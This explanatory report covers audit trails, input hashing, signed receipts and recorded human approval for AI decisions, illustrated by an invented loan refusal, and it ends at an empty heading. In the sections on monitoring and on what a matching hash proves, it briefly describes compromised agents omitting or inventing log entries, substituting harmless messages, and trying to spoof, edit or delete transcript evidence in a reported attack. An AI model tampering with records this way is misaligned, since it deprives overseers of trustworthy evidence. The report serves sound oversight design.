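# Audit trails and proof receipts for high-stakes AI decisions: input hashing, tool-call traces and recorded human approval

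## What a verifiable record of an AI decision is for

A verifiable record of an AI decision is data about one decision that an AI system took part in, kept in a form that someone outside the organisation can check. Lenders, hospitals and employers use AI systems to read documents, look up facts and recommend outcomes, and sometimes to act directly, for example by paying an invoice or sending a legal notice. When a decision goes wrong, or someone suspects that it has, people rely on what the organisation recorded at the time to find out what information the system had, what it did and who approved the result.

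A *decision record* is everything kept about one such decision: the inputs, the actions, the rule applied, the approval and the outcome. Auditors draw it from an *audit trail*, the ordered log of events. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) also requires an audit trail to make tampering evident and to link technical facts, such as the model version and its settings, to the people who approved them. The *operator*, the organisation that runs the AI system, usually keeps the log too, which causes much of the difficulty in verifying the record.

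### An invented loan refusal

An *AI agent* is software, usually built around a language model, that plans its own steps and acts with little or no human intervention. Unlike a chatbot, which returns control to the user after answering a question, an agent continues until it has finished the task or reached a point where it must stop.

Agents act through *tool calls*, which are requests to outside software, such as a database query or a payment. An agent uses the result of each call in its next step.

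A *trace* is the ordered record of one run: the calls to the model, the tool calls and their results.

Take an invented case. A lender runs an agent that prepares decisions on personal loans. An applicant uploads a payslip, and the agent reads from it a monthly income of 3,200. The agent then makes a tool call to a credit bureau, a company that holds people's borrowing histories, and gets back debts of 1,450 a month. The lender's rule caps the ratio of monthly debts to monthly income at 43%. The agent computes

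1,450 ÷ 3,200 = 45.3%

and recommends refusal. A loan officer approves the recommendation, and the lender turns the applicant down.

The payslip was out of date. The applicant's true income was 3,600 a month, which gives

1,450 ÷ 3,600 = 40.3%

and puts the loan within the limit. With debts of 1,450, in fact, any income above about 3,372 would have passed. Nobody in the story lied and no software broke down. The arithmetic is correct, the bureau's figure is correct, and the officer really did approve. One input was stale, and the lender refused a loan that its own rule allowed.

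### Who needs the record

The applicant wants to know why the lender refused, and whether the reason holds up. Since 1976, creditors in the United States have had to send applicants they refuse a notice of the principal reasons. These must describe the "factors actually considered or scored" (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, 2026). *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) identifies the danger of accepting any plausible reason: a creditor could name something innocuous to conceal a refusal based on a protected characteristic. But the creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the invented case, "debts too high in relation to income" would be an accurate reason, because the agent did weigh that ratio, but it would not tell the applicant about the 3,200.

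European law gives the applicant more rights. An Austrian telephone operator turned a customer away because of an automated credit assessment, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a person is entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made, according to Agence Europe's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision*. Article 18(8) of Directive (EU) 2023/2225, on consumer credit, provides for human intervention where a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness. The consumer can obtain a clear explanation, give their own view and request a review, according to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*. An applicant who saw an outdated "income: 3,200" in such an explanation could send in a current payslip the same day.

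The lender then has to correct the file while preserving it as evidence. *Distance from the Truth* (2026), a paper on vetting merchants, recommends keeping the original source and decision, and appending the corrected evidence, the reason for the correction and the new outcome. Overwriting 3,200 with 3,600 would make the refusal look inexplicable and destroy the proof of what went wrong.

A reviewer inside the lender instead wants to know whether the system was running as the lender had set it up. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's risk team needs to know which model version, prompts and settings were in use that day, and who approved the release. The researchers argue that in many organisations these facts are scattered across configuration files, engineering tools and email threads.

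Guda and colleagues had the same problem in a real deployment, where agents checked the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. Internal audit, not security testing, found the most important failures. Nobody could match the tool-call logs to their cases. A superseded policy had also stayed in the document store, so the agents kept demanding verification from customers who no longer had to provide it.

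Regulators examine a firm's control over its systems as well as individual decisions. US bank supervisors revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026 but excluded generative and agentic AI. On 4 November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for evaluating those technologies, but it creates no new requirements, PYMNTS reports in *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI*. In the European Union, Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. This requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. But Zhao (2026) notes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the article does not specify which records would settle any particular claim about a system. A lender could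 log a great deal and still be unable to prove that a person approved each loan refusal.

A court wants to know the grounds on which the decision-maker acted at the time. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, takes this idea from US administrative law, where judges assess a government agency's action on the grounds it gave when it acted and treat later reasons with suspicion. That doctrine does not govern a private lender's loan decisions, but its reasoning still applies because a reader cannot tell an honest account written later from a rationalisation. If the loan officer writes up the refusal only after the applicant's lawyer has called, even a truthful memo is weak evidence.

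Business partners can lose money on decisions they did not make. Fannie Mae buys home loans from US lenders, and its *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) allows it to require a lender to disclose what types of AI it used, why and how it used them, and with what safeguards. In corporate lending, Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) points to a bank that has taken a share of the loan and to the officer who works back through the file after a default. These readers want evidence that someone who understood the borrower made the decision. They would have no interest in the invented refusal, since a refused loan cannot default, but they would care about a loan approved on a stale payslip that *overstated* income.

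### Monitoring and audit

Most AI systems already produce many logs for monitoring. Engineers use them to find out which call timed out, why costs jumped or where an agent got stuck in a loop. The operator wants to fix the fault, so gains nothing from a false entry. An audit trail has to convince someone who does not take the operator's word, so it needs a higher standard for what it records, and deciding who should write it is much harder.

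Guda and colleagues found that most agent frameworks log enough for debugging. In their deployment, however, none of the frameworks produced a record of each decision that could support a refusal notice, so the team had to build extra tooling. This was partly because each decision was spread across several steps. One agent fetched documents, another reasoned over them and a third combined the results, so the team had to use the messages between agents, rather than the calls to the models, as its main unit of evidence.

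For the loan, a monitoring log might contain the line "bureau query, success, 0.4 seconds", which is almost all an engineer needs. The applicant needs the query itself, the 1,450 it returned, and a case number linking both to the refusal. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes a useful distinction between covering an action in a log and being able to recover what happened from it, and this log only covers the action.

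The record of human approval can just as easily leave out too much. An entry that reads "approved by loan officer, 10:14" doesn't show whether the officer opened the payslip or saw only "ratio 45.3%, refuse" and a button. According to the trade publication TechTarget, a central difference between ordinary logs and what it calls a decision trail is that the trail must preserve what the reviewer saw. TechTarget adds that a dashboard can show that an agent completed a step but cannot prove that the agent should have taken it.

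In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) observes that the party being audited usually produces the log. A compromised agent can omit or invent entries, and an operator can rewrite the log before anyone else reads it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) compares audit arrangements by the faults they can detect, and finds that after-the-fact rewriting can be detected only if an outside party has witnessed the log.

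Tampering with records is a practical concern. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners on record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who had seen such record-keeping change their organisation described the change as positive, but some said colleagues had adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them. Only two of the approaches to agent oversight that Nian and colleagues surveyed offered any means of detecting tampering.

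Monitoring and audit can use the same stream of events, so an operator does not have to build everything twice. According to *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), an audit record also needs rules for how long to keep it, who may read it, how to protect it and who is responsible for it.

### Hashes, signatures and receipts

Cryptography supplies some of the protection that a distrustful reader needs.

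A *hash* is a fixed-length fingerprint of data that changes if any bit of the data changes. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 256-bit hash whether the input is a one-page payslip or a thousand-page contract. If the lender stores the payslip's hash when the agent reads the file, anyone who later obtains a copy can compute its hash and check whether it matches the file the agent read.

A *digital signature* is a value made with a private key, which the signer keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed a statement and that it hasn't changed since, but a valid signature is not evidence that the statement is true.

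A *receipt*, which vendors also call a "proof receipt", is a small signed statement that one action or decision took place. An outsider can check it without asking its issuer. Figuera's version contains the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time. The service that received the agent's call signs it, so the credit bureau, not the lender, would vouch for the query about the applicant's debts. In several rival designs, the operator's own platform signs the receipt, which makes it less persuasive to someone who distrusts the operator.

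### Three questions about any record

Suppose the applicant's lawyer obtains the decision record, and its hashes and signatures are valid. How much the lawyer has learned depends on three separate questions.

Integrity means that the entries in a record have not changed since they were written. Where the record may be used as evidence between opposing parties, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires that any alteration be detectable. Hashes and signatures are the main ways to detect alterations, along with techniques that link log entries so that a change to one affects the rest. In the loan example, integrity means that the agent logged the figure of 3,200 on the day of the decision and that nobody entered it after the complaint.

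A log is complete if it contains every event that belongs in it. The applicant may have uploaded two payslips when the agent logged only one, or the agent may have queried the bureau twice and kept only the worse answer. Every surviving entry could be authentic, and the log would still be misleading. Zhao treats completeness as a separate condition from integrity because no field in a log can reveal an event that nobody recorded. To check for omissions, the lawyer would need a record kept by someone else, such as the bureau's own list of the queries it answered.

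A true record may still describe a bad decision, so Brandes separates the soundness of a decision from the form, specificity and fidelity of its record. Software can check whether the record has the required form, but a reader has to judge whether its entries are specific enough to use. Checking fidelity, which means whether the record's statements are true, requires evidence from outside the record.

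The loan record could pass the first two tests and most of the third. The payslip did show 3,200, but the refusal relied on the false claim that the applicant earns 3,200. Hashes and signatures can't reveal that error. The date on the payslip might, if the lender recorded it and someone checked it.

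## What the record must contain

The EU AI Act sets a legal minimum for the logs of some AI systems, but an operator could meet it and still be unable to explain why a loan was refused. Researchers have proposed more detailed records of both each action an agent takes and the decision that follows.

### The EU AI Act's minimum

The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system in its work. A lender that buys its loan agent from a software company is a deployer, and a lender that builds its own is both.

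The automatic logging that Article 12 requires must span a high-risk system's lifetime and cover events relevant to three purposes, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or which may lead to a substantial modification of it
- helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market
- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation

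The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, so these duties would cover the invented lender's agent. But all three purposes concern how the system behaves as a product. If the agent logged the start and end of each run, any errors, the model version and the share of applications it recommends refusing, the log would meet much of what Article 12 requires without containing the applicant's income or the loan officer's name.

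Article 12 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, such as by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. These systems must be able to record when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. Article 12 has no equivalent requirement to record which officer approved a loan refusal.

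Article 26(2) still requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many teams point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends keeping evidence of the named reviewer, their authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, where problems are escalated, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

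The Act also requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months under Article 19, according to Baig and Kazmi's *Article 19*. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, as the European Commission's *Article 26* shows. The period must suit the system's purpose, so some systems will need longer, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change it. Both duties cover only logs the company controls. If the loan agent runs on its vendor's servers, the lender may hold few of the logs, and the applicant's lawyer would have to get the rest from the vendor.

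Banks and other regulated financial firms must keep the logs with the documentation that EU financial services law already requires. An ordinary employer that screens job applicants with an AI system has no such rule. If six months counts as long enough to keep logs, the employer could delete the log of a January rejection in August, before the candidate complains.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and national supervisory arrangements, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

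The Act will also exempt systems already in use before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly after it. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that launches its agent in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could avoid the logging duties altogether. Most lenders will probably update their agents before long, but it isn't obvious which updates would count as significant.

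### The draft logging standards

Standards bodies are writing two documents that describe logs in more detail. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, contains general technical requirements for logging by AI systems. Its European companion, prEN 18229-1 from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), connects logging to the duties in the AI Act. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a European standard, products that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

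Neither standard was final in June 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that month that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. The catalogue entry for the European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists a forecast publication date of 30 May 2027, which would leave companies six months to apply it before the first deadline.

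An earlier draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes the usual parts of a log entry: the time, the source, a code for the type of event, the data and the severity. An entry for the invented loan might read "10:12, loan agent, recommendation, refuse at ratio 45.3%, routine". Providers must choose which events to log according to risk, and explain and justify their criteria in the technical documentation. The draft's introduction says that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

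The European draft also counts an expected change that fails to happen as an event. An approval that never arrived would therefore be something to log, which matters because a missing approval is easy to overlook among thousands of successful entries. Where a dangerous situation could cause irreversible harm, the draft says the provider must ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and trace its source.

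CEN's draft defines *traceability* under Article 12 as being able to reconstruct enough from the logs for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An agent that correctly reads an old payslip and applies the 43% limit would pass both checks. The definition does not include the applicant among those who need to reconstruct anything.

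The draft also uses *integrity* more broadly than most security engineers do, to cover both accuracy and completeness. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a log that has integrity in the usual sense but not in CEN's.

### Eight fields for each action

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a design for a record of every action an agent takes, including tool calls, requests to other agents and changes to files or databases. The paper argues that agents that run for hours fail mainly through a wrong sequence of actions, not one wrong answer. An investigator therefore needs to know what the agent had read, which checks it had passed and whom it had consulted before each step.

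Each entry has eight fields. *Intent* is the action the model proposed, stored as a tool name and its arguments. *Policy evaluation* lists the guardrails, or automatic checks, run on the proposal. It also gives the policy version and whether each check allowed the action, denied it or referred it to someone else. *Human approval* records whether a person authorised the action, who that person was, what approval prompt they saw, and when they answered. For a routine query to the credit bureau, the lender might record that it required no approval.

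*Execution* is the exact call that the software sent to the bureau, and *effects* are what the call returned or changed, here debts of 1,450 a month. Intent and execution need separate fields because other software sits between the model and the tool. If the model proposed a query about one applicant and that software sent a query about another, an investigator would need both fields to find where the mistake arose.

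The last three fields record origins. *Context provenance* identifies the documents and earlier tool results that the agent used, and whether it was working in a test environment or with real customers. *Code provenance* identifies the versions of the agent, its tools and any add-on skills. *Delegation provenance* identifies the agent that requested the action, the matching entry in that agent's log, and how much authority that agent passed on. This field would have helped the identity-checking team described earlier, whose agents shared each decision.

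The designers left out the model's written reasoning because it varies between providers and model versions, raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may be covered by a provider contract that forbids customers to log it. Their record therefore contains what the agent proposed to do, but not why. An investigator could establish from it that the agent relied on the payslip, but could not tell whether the agent noticed the payslip's date and dismissed it or never noticed it.

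Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in invented agent logs, then compared lookups on these fields with text searches of a plain log. The text searches returned 79 entries for the guardrail check on a destructive command and 13 for a delegated action, with only one relevant entry in each case. The field lookups returned exactly the relevant entries. Investigators of real incidents might gain less, because the researchers chose both the failures and the queries, and a mature audit product would have performed better than a plain log.

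The eight fields suit actions better than decisions. "Policy evaluation" covers whether the agent is allowed to query the bureau, while the lender's 43% limit is a rule about who gets a loan. A lender could program the limit as a guardrail and record it there, but the schema would still have no field for how long the refusal lasts or how the applicant can contest it. The designers state that they do not aim for completeness.

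Other proposals cover less. Developers have submitted formats for agent logs and receipts as Internet-Drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. Anyone may submit a draft, and it has no standing as a standard, so a vendor's claim to follow an "IETF draft" is not evidence that the IETF has endorsed anything. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe one such draft, which defines an audit format with linked entries and optional signatures. They object that it offers no way to disclose one entry while keeping the others private, and that it comes with no published evaluation. Optional signatures are a serious weakness in a dispute, because an outsider has little reason to believe that an unsigned entry came from the party it names.

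### Ten questions for each decision

Brandes starts from the decision instead of the action. Organisations usually keep a decision's inputs and result, but often lose the step in between, where someone applied a rule and gave the case a status such as "refused". Later readers then take the status to mean more than it did. Another lender might read "refused" as "not creditworthy", when the first lender had found only that one ratio was too high on one day.

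According to Brandes, a reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain why the case received its status, identify what people may and may not rely on that status for, re-derive the decision from the same material, and challenge it. Ten questions follow from these four uses.

| | Question | Uses that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What did someone assert, and who asserted it? | explain, re-derive, challenge |
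| 2 | Why was the matter not already settled? | explain, bound |
| 3 | What material did the decision rest on? | explain, re-derive, challenge |
| 4 | Who or what decided? | explain, challenge |
| 5 | Which rule applied, and how? | explain, re-derive, challenge |
| 6 | What status resulted, where does it hold and for how long? | all four |
| 7 | What does the status not establish? | bound |
| 8 | What has to remain true for the status to hold? | bound, challenge |
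| 9 | Can someone re-derive the decision, and which parts can nobody repeat? | re-derive |
| 10 | Where can someone challenge it, and on what grounds? | challenge |

Brandes justifies each question with a removal test, which checks whether a reader would lose any of the four uses if a record answered only the other nine questions. Without the rule, the applicant's lawyer would know that the income was 3,200 and the debts 1,450, but not why those figures led to a refusal. An applicant with a new payslip would not know where to send it if the record didn't explain how to challenge the decision.

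The test is a good argument against dropping any of the ten, but Brandes acknowledges that it does not prove ten are enough. Someone else could divide the same content differently. Brandes also wrote the questions with his own record format in mind, which he had designed a few months earlier.

The question about why the matter was unsettled is useful even for a loan. Brandes says that if a fixed rule decides a case mechanically, there was no decision to record and an ordinary event log is enough. The lender's rule seems mechanical, since 45.3% is more than 43%, but it uses the applicant's *current* income, and somebody has to judge whether a payslip proves it. An officer who had to write down what was uncertain would have had a reason to check the payslip's date.

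When a model contributes to a decision, Brandes would keep its output with the evidence and record separately who adopted it and under which rule. The agent's recommendation to refuse is then evidence the officer considered, like the payslip and the bureau's reply. Brandes cites the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe, who suggested that the law may need a way for officials to show that they did not simply adopt a system's output. Recording the adoption separately helps with this.

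Other formats for recording reasons omit some of these answers. TRACE, a 2026 schema for the reasoning of AI agents, has fields for evidence, for the step from evidence to conclusion, and for facts that would defeat the conclusion. Brandes found no field in it for how long a status lasts or how to challenge it. Software teams have long kept short documents explaining their design decisions, but these have no place for the authority behind a decision, since the team can revisit its own choices at any time.

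Writing all this down takes time and exposes the organisation to more criticism. Brandes recommends the full record only where people who took no part in a decision will rely on its result and reading too much into it would matter. A loan refusal meets both conditions, unlike an agent's decision to retry a failed query, which meets neither.

### What a format check can catch

A lender that refuses thousands of loans will want software to check its records. The usual tool is a *schema*, a machine-readable description of the fields a record must have. Brandes tested how well a schema detects faults, using a format with 17 required top-level parts. He invented three records in this format, covering a disputed label in a dataset, an image released for a campaign, and a change to a clinical trial's registry entry. He then made 164 defective copies, each with a single fault.

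The schema rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required part and accepted the other 113. Of the accepted copies, 60 had an empty field where an answer should have been, 23 lacked a field that their subject area required, and 30 contained contradictions, such as citing evidence that the record did not list. Brandes then removed as much from the records as the schema allowed. The result was still valid even though all 19 answer fields were empty, including those for the claim, the rule and the route for a challenge.

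Brandes chose the faults and designed most of them to get past the schema, so these figures do not measure how often schemas miss faults in practice. The nearly empty record is better evidence, because one example is enough to prove that a valid record can be useless.

Brandes wrote three more checks, for subject-specific fields, empty answers and contradictions, and together they caught every remaining fault. One of them compares the decision time with the record's creation time and by default flags a gap of more than 24 hours. It would catch the refusal memo an officer writes after the lawyer's call, provided the officer dates it honestly.

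The checks could not distinguish a specific answer from boilerplate. Five example records that came with the format passed every check, although all five used the same text about how to challenge the decision, whether the case concerned a label or a piece of software. Another example had a fault closer to the loan case. A record about a clinical trial applied a rule that depended on when enrolment began, but listed no evidence of that date. It passed because every field was filled in.

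### Platform moderation as a test case

Content moderation already produces very large numbers of real decision records. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service that restricts a user's content or account must give the user a statement of reasons. Online platforms also submit their statements to a public database, which listed more than 4.7 billion of them on 16 November 2026. Brandes compared the database's 35-field format with the ten questions.

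The format fully covers four questions: what material the platform considered, who decided, which rule applied and what restriction resulted. It partly covers two more. It identifies the content but does not separately record what someone asserted about it, and it can limit the meaning of a restriction only through a yes-or-no field on whether the content was illegal. It has no field for the other four: why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone could re-derive it, and how to challenge it.

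The last gap exists partly because the public entry has no place for redress options, although the law requires the statement sent to the user to explain them. Lenders may have a similar problem. A refusal letter and an internal file can contain different information about the same decision, so an auditor who sees only the file might wrongly conclude that the lender never told the applicant how to object.

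Brandes then examined 25 published statements from 25 platforms. The format has a field for explaining why the content fell under the rule, and he had expected most platforms to use it properly. Eighteen of the statements gave no such explanation in any free text, or 24 on a stricter reading. None included a way to challenge the decision. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked its work. Nearly all the statements came from one day, so the counts are only a rough guide to the full database.

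Some individual statements show that making a field compulsory does not guarantee a useful or accurate entry. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts it relied on. Another explained that its team did not know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision so that the upload would work.

In the best statement in the sample, a platform explained that it had removed a browser extension for requesting two permissions the extension did not use, and it named both. The developer could check that reason and fix the fault the same day. An equally specific loan refusal would give the reason as "debts of 1,450 against an income of 3,200, from a payslip dated 31 January", and the applicant could immediately find any error.

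### The loan refusal as a filled record

The record below combines the ten questions with the parts of the eight-field schema that they leave out, such as the software version. The dates, names and version numbers are invented, as is the loan. The record contains only what the lender could have known on the day, so it omits the applicant's true income of 3,600. It includes the payslip's date, which shows that the payslip was more than seven months old when the officer accepted it.

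| What a reader needs to know | Entry in the record | Items to keep with it |
|---|---|---|
| What someone asserted | At 10:12 on 14 September 2026, the loan agent recommended refusing application 4471 | The agent's full output |
| Why the matter was unsettled | The lending policy requires proof of current income, and the officer had to judge whether the payslip provided it | The policy's section on proof of income |
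| Material considered | Payslip dated 31 January 2026, monthly income 3,200; credit bureau's reply at 10:11, monthly debts 1,450 | The payslip and its hash; the query and the bureau's full reply |
| Who decided | M. Weber, loan officer with authority over personal loans, at 10:14; the agent only recommended | The signed approval and a copy of the screen that Weber saw |
| Rule and its application | Policy version 7 limits debts to 43% of income; 1,450 ÷ 3,200 = 45.3%, so the application fails | The policy text in force that day |
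| Resulting status | Refused, for this application only; the applicant may apply again at any time | The letter to the applicant |
| What the refusal does not establish | That the applicant still earns 3,200, or would fail another lender's test | None |
| What has to remain true | Monthly income no higher than about 3,372, if debts remain at 1,450 | None |
| Whether someone can re-derive it | Yes for the ratio; no for Weber's judgement that the payslip was current | The figures and the formula |
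| How to challenge it | Send a newer payslip, or evidence of an error in the bureau's figure, to the lending review desk; a different officer will decide | The review procedure |
| Permission for the agent's actions | The guardrail for customer data allowed the bureau query | The guardrail's version and result |
| Software in use | Loan agent 3.2, with its model, prompt and tool versions | Hashes of the agent's software and tools |
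| Delegation | A document-reading agent extracted the income at the loan agent's request | The matching entry in that agent's log |
| Effects | The loan system changed the application to "refused" at 10:15 and sent the letter at 10:20 | The loan system's own log entries |
| When the lender made the record | 10:21 on 14 September 2026 | A timestamp from outside the lender, if it has one |

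## Hashing the inputs

To hash the inputs to a decision, the lender collects everything the model received and writes it in a fixed format. It then computes a SHA-256 hash of that content, puts the hash in the decision record, and stores the content elsewhere. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes much the same sequence and recommends that sensitive content stay in the organisation's own storage and only hashes go to outside parties.

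### Collecting what the model saw

A model's answer depends on much more than the question. Each request that the loan agent sends to its model may contain:

- system instructions, which are the lender's standing directions to the model
- the prompt, here the task of preparing a decision on application 4471
- text from retrieved documents, such as the payslip and the lending policy
- tool results, such as the bureau's reply
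- settings, such as the model version and the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary

An agent usually calls its model several times during one task. The loan agent sent its first request before the bureau replied and included the reply in a later request, so the lender needs a hash of each one.

The Internet-Draft *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) proposes a receipt with a single hash of the whole request, including its settings. To check that hash, the applicant's lawyer would need the whole request, which contains system instructions the lender may not want to reveal. Hashing each document separately avoids this problem, and the schema by Bindschaedler and colleagues includes separate hashes for retrieved sources. The lender can store both kinds of hash.

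The payslip needs two hashes, one of the PDF and one of the text extracted from it. A document-reading agent extracted the income, so the loan agent's model received the text "3,200" and not the file. If the document-reading agent had misread 3,600 as 3,200, a hash of the PDF alone would not show which figure the loan agent received.

The hash also depends on where the software computes it. In Chueayen's format, the hash covers the request as the caller sent it, before any redaction, so that the caller can reproduce the hash. But if the lender's software removes the applicant's name before passing the request on, the hash covers a request the model never received. The format also provides receipts for blocked requests, which never reach a model. To record what the model received, the lender should hash each request at the last point the lender controls. A vendor that hosts the model may still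 add its own instructions after that.

### Putting the data in canonical form

A PDF is a fixed sequence of bytes, so the lender can hash it directly. Structured data is harder. Most of it travels as JSON, a text format for named values, and JSON allows many spellings of the same content:

```
{"income": 3200.00, "date": "2026-01-31"}
{"date":"2026-01-31","income":3200}
```

The first line is 41 bytes long and the second is 35, so SHA-256 gives them unrelated hashes. Suppose the lender hashes the first line, loads the data into a database and later exports it as the second. The hashes won't match, and an honest lender will look as if it has tampered with the figures.

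*Canonicalization* prevents this by writing data in one fixed byte form, so that the same content always gives the same hash. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) sets out a method for JSON. Software removes the spaces between elements, sorts the names, writes every number and string in a prescribed way, and encodes the result as UTF-8, the usual byte encoding for text. Both lines above then become the second one. List items stay in their original order, because that order may carry meaning.

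RFC 8785 uses a number format that represents every whole number exactly only up to 9,007,199,254,740,992. Ordinary software would round a customer reference of 9,007,199,254,740,993 down to that figure, so two customers' references could produce the same hash. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as strings. The standard also leaves text unchanged, although Unicode can represent "é" either as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. Two records of an applicant called José can therefore look identical on screen but have different hashes.

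The main alternative is CBOR, a compact binary format that can also encode the same data in more than one way. In *CBOR Serialization and Determinism*, Lundblade (2026) gives the example of the list [1, 2], which software can write as the bytes 82 01 02 or 9f 01 02 ff. Deterministic CBOR removes this choice by requiring the shortest form of each number, a stated length for each list and a fixed order for named values.

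The two methods differ on what counts as the same content. *CBOR Common Deterministic Encoding (CDE)* (Bormann, 2025) encodes whole numbers differently from decimal ones, so 3200 becomes 19 0c 80 and 3200.0 becomes f9 6a 40. If the lender's software reads "3200.00" as a decimal number, the two lines above will still have different hashes in CBOR.

| | RFC 8785 JSON | Deterministic CBOR |
|---|---|---|
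| Output | Text that people can read | Binary data |
| Size of the example | 35 bytes | 27 bytes, with 3200 as an integer |
| 3200 and 3200.0 | Same hash | Different hashes |
| Very large whole numbers | Must be written as strings | Exact |
| Files and other raw bytes | Must be converted to text | Stored directly |

Bindschaedler and colleagues chose CBOR because JSON is ambiguous about numbers, the order of names and Unicode. That argument is weaker against RFC 8785, which settles the first two, and neither RFC 8785 nor CBOR merges the two versions of "é". A better reason to prefer CBOR is that it can represent large numbers exactly. But JSON is easier to inspect, and many systems already use it.

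Neither method has a fully settled specification. RFC 8785 is informational, not an internet standard. CBOR is a standard and includes basic deterministic rules, but the working group set aside Bormann's more detailed draft for lack of consensus, according to McNally, a developer who wrote a competing proposal. Lundblade's draft is the group's newer attempt. A lender should therefore record which rules, and which version, it used for each hash.

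Canonicalization is often avoidable. Lundblade points out that deterministic encoding is necessary only when parties construct the data independently instead of passing along the exact bytes. If the lender archives the exact bytes it hashed for each request, the lawyer can hash the archived copy. But the credit bureau might need to reproduce the hash of its reply from its own database, and then both companies must follow the same encoding rules.

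They must also agree on field names and formats, because no canonical form will give "2026-01-31" and "31 January 2026" the same hash, or treat "income" and "monthly_income" as the same field. Bormann leaves such choices to each application.

### What a matching hash proves

If the payslip's SHA-256 hash matches the one in the record, the lender has produced the same content it hashed originally. This assumes that the lender has not also replaced the stored hash, which is why logs link their entries to one another. The applicant can run the same test on their own copy of the uploaded file.

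The test is only as reliable as the hash function, and nobody has published two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, for cryptography that should withstand quantum computers. One of those standards builds digital signatures from hash functions, including SHA-256, so the announcement is no reason to stop using SHA-256. Brömme uses the longer SHA-512 in his examples as a conservative choice for records that must last many years.

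The outdated payslip passes verification because the hash check does not test whether the stated income was true or still current. A newer payslip showing 3,600 would have a different hash, but the lawyer could conclude from this only that the files differ.

A match does not prove that the model used the content, either. The payslip's text could have been in the request without affecting the answer, and other evidence is needed to trace a sentence of the answer to its source. The hash alone does not even show that the request reached the model. Chueayen describes the hash as a way to test a candidate request that the verifier already holds, and says it cannot establish that anyone presented that request to the system.

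The recording software may also have captured the wrong thing. Brömme warns that a compromised system could suppress the real message and commit to a harmless substitute, which would then pass every check. He cites an investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence. Software that the agent cannot alter should therefore capture and hash the agent's inputs.

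A mismatch does not prove that someone tampered with the file. If the applicant downloads the January payslip again, the employer's website may generate a new PDF with a new creation time. The page would look the same, but the hash would differ.

### Keeping the content

Retaining the inputs matters as much as hashing them, because nobody can recover a payslip from its hash. If the lender deletes the file, the 64 characters in the record show only that the lender once held a file, not what it contained. The applicant might still have a copy of the payslip, but only the lender has its system instructions and the exact request sent to the model.

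A lender could keep its logs for years but lose the hashed documents much sooner, for instance because the two have different deletion schedules. Keeping a link to a document is riskier than keeping a copy. If the record contains a hash of the lending policy and a link to the page where the policy appeared, the hash will no longer match the page after its next update. An encrypted document is also lost if the lender loses the key.

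An operator that publishes hashes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls, could still produce the content that helps its case and report the rest as missing. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish only hashes there, and they say the operator must separately agree with its business partners or regulator on where to store the content and when to disclose it.

### Guessing short inputs

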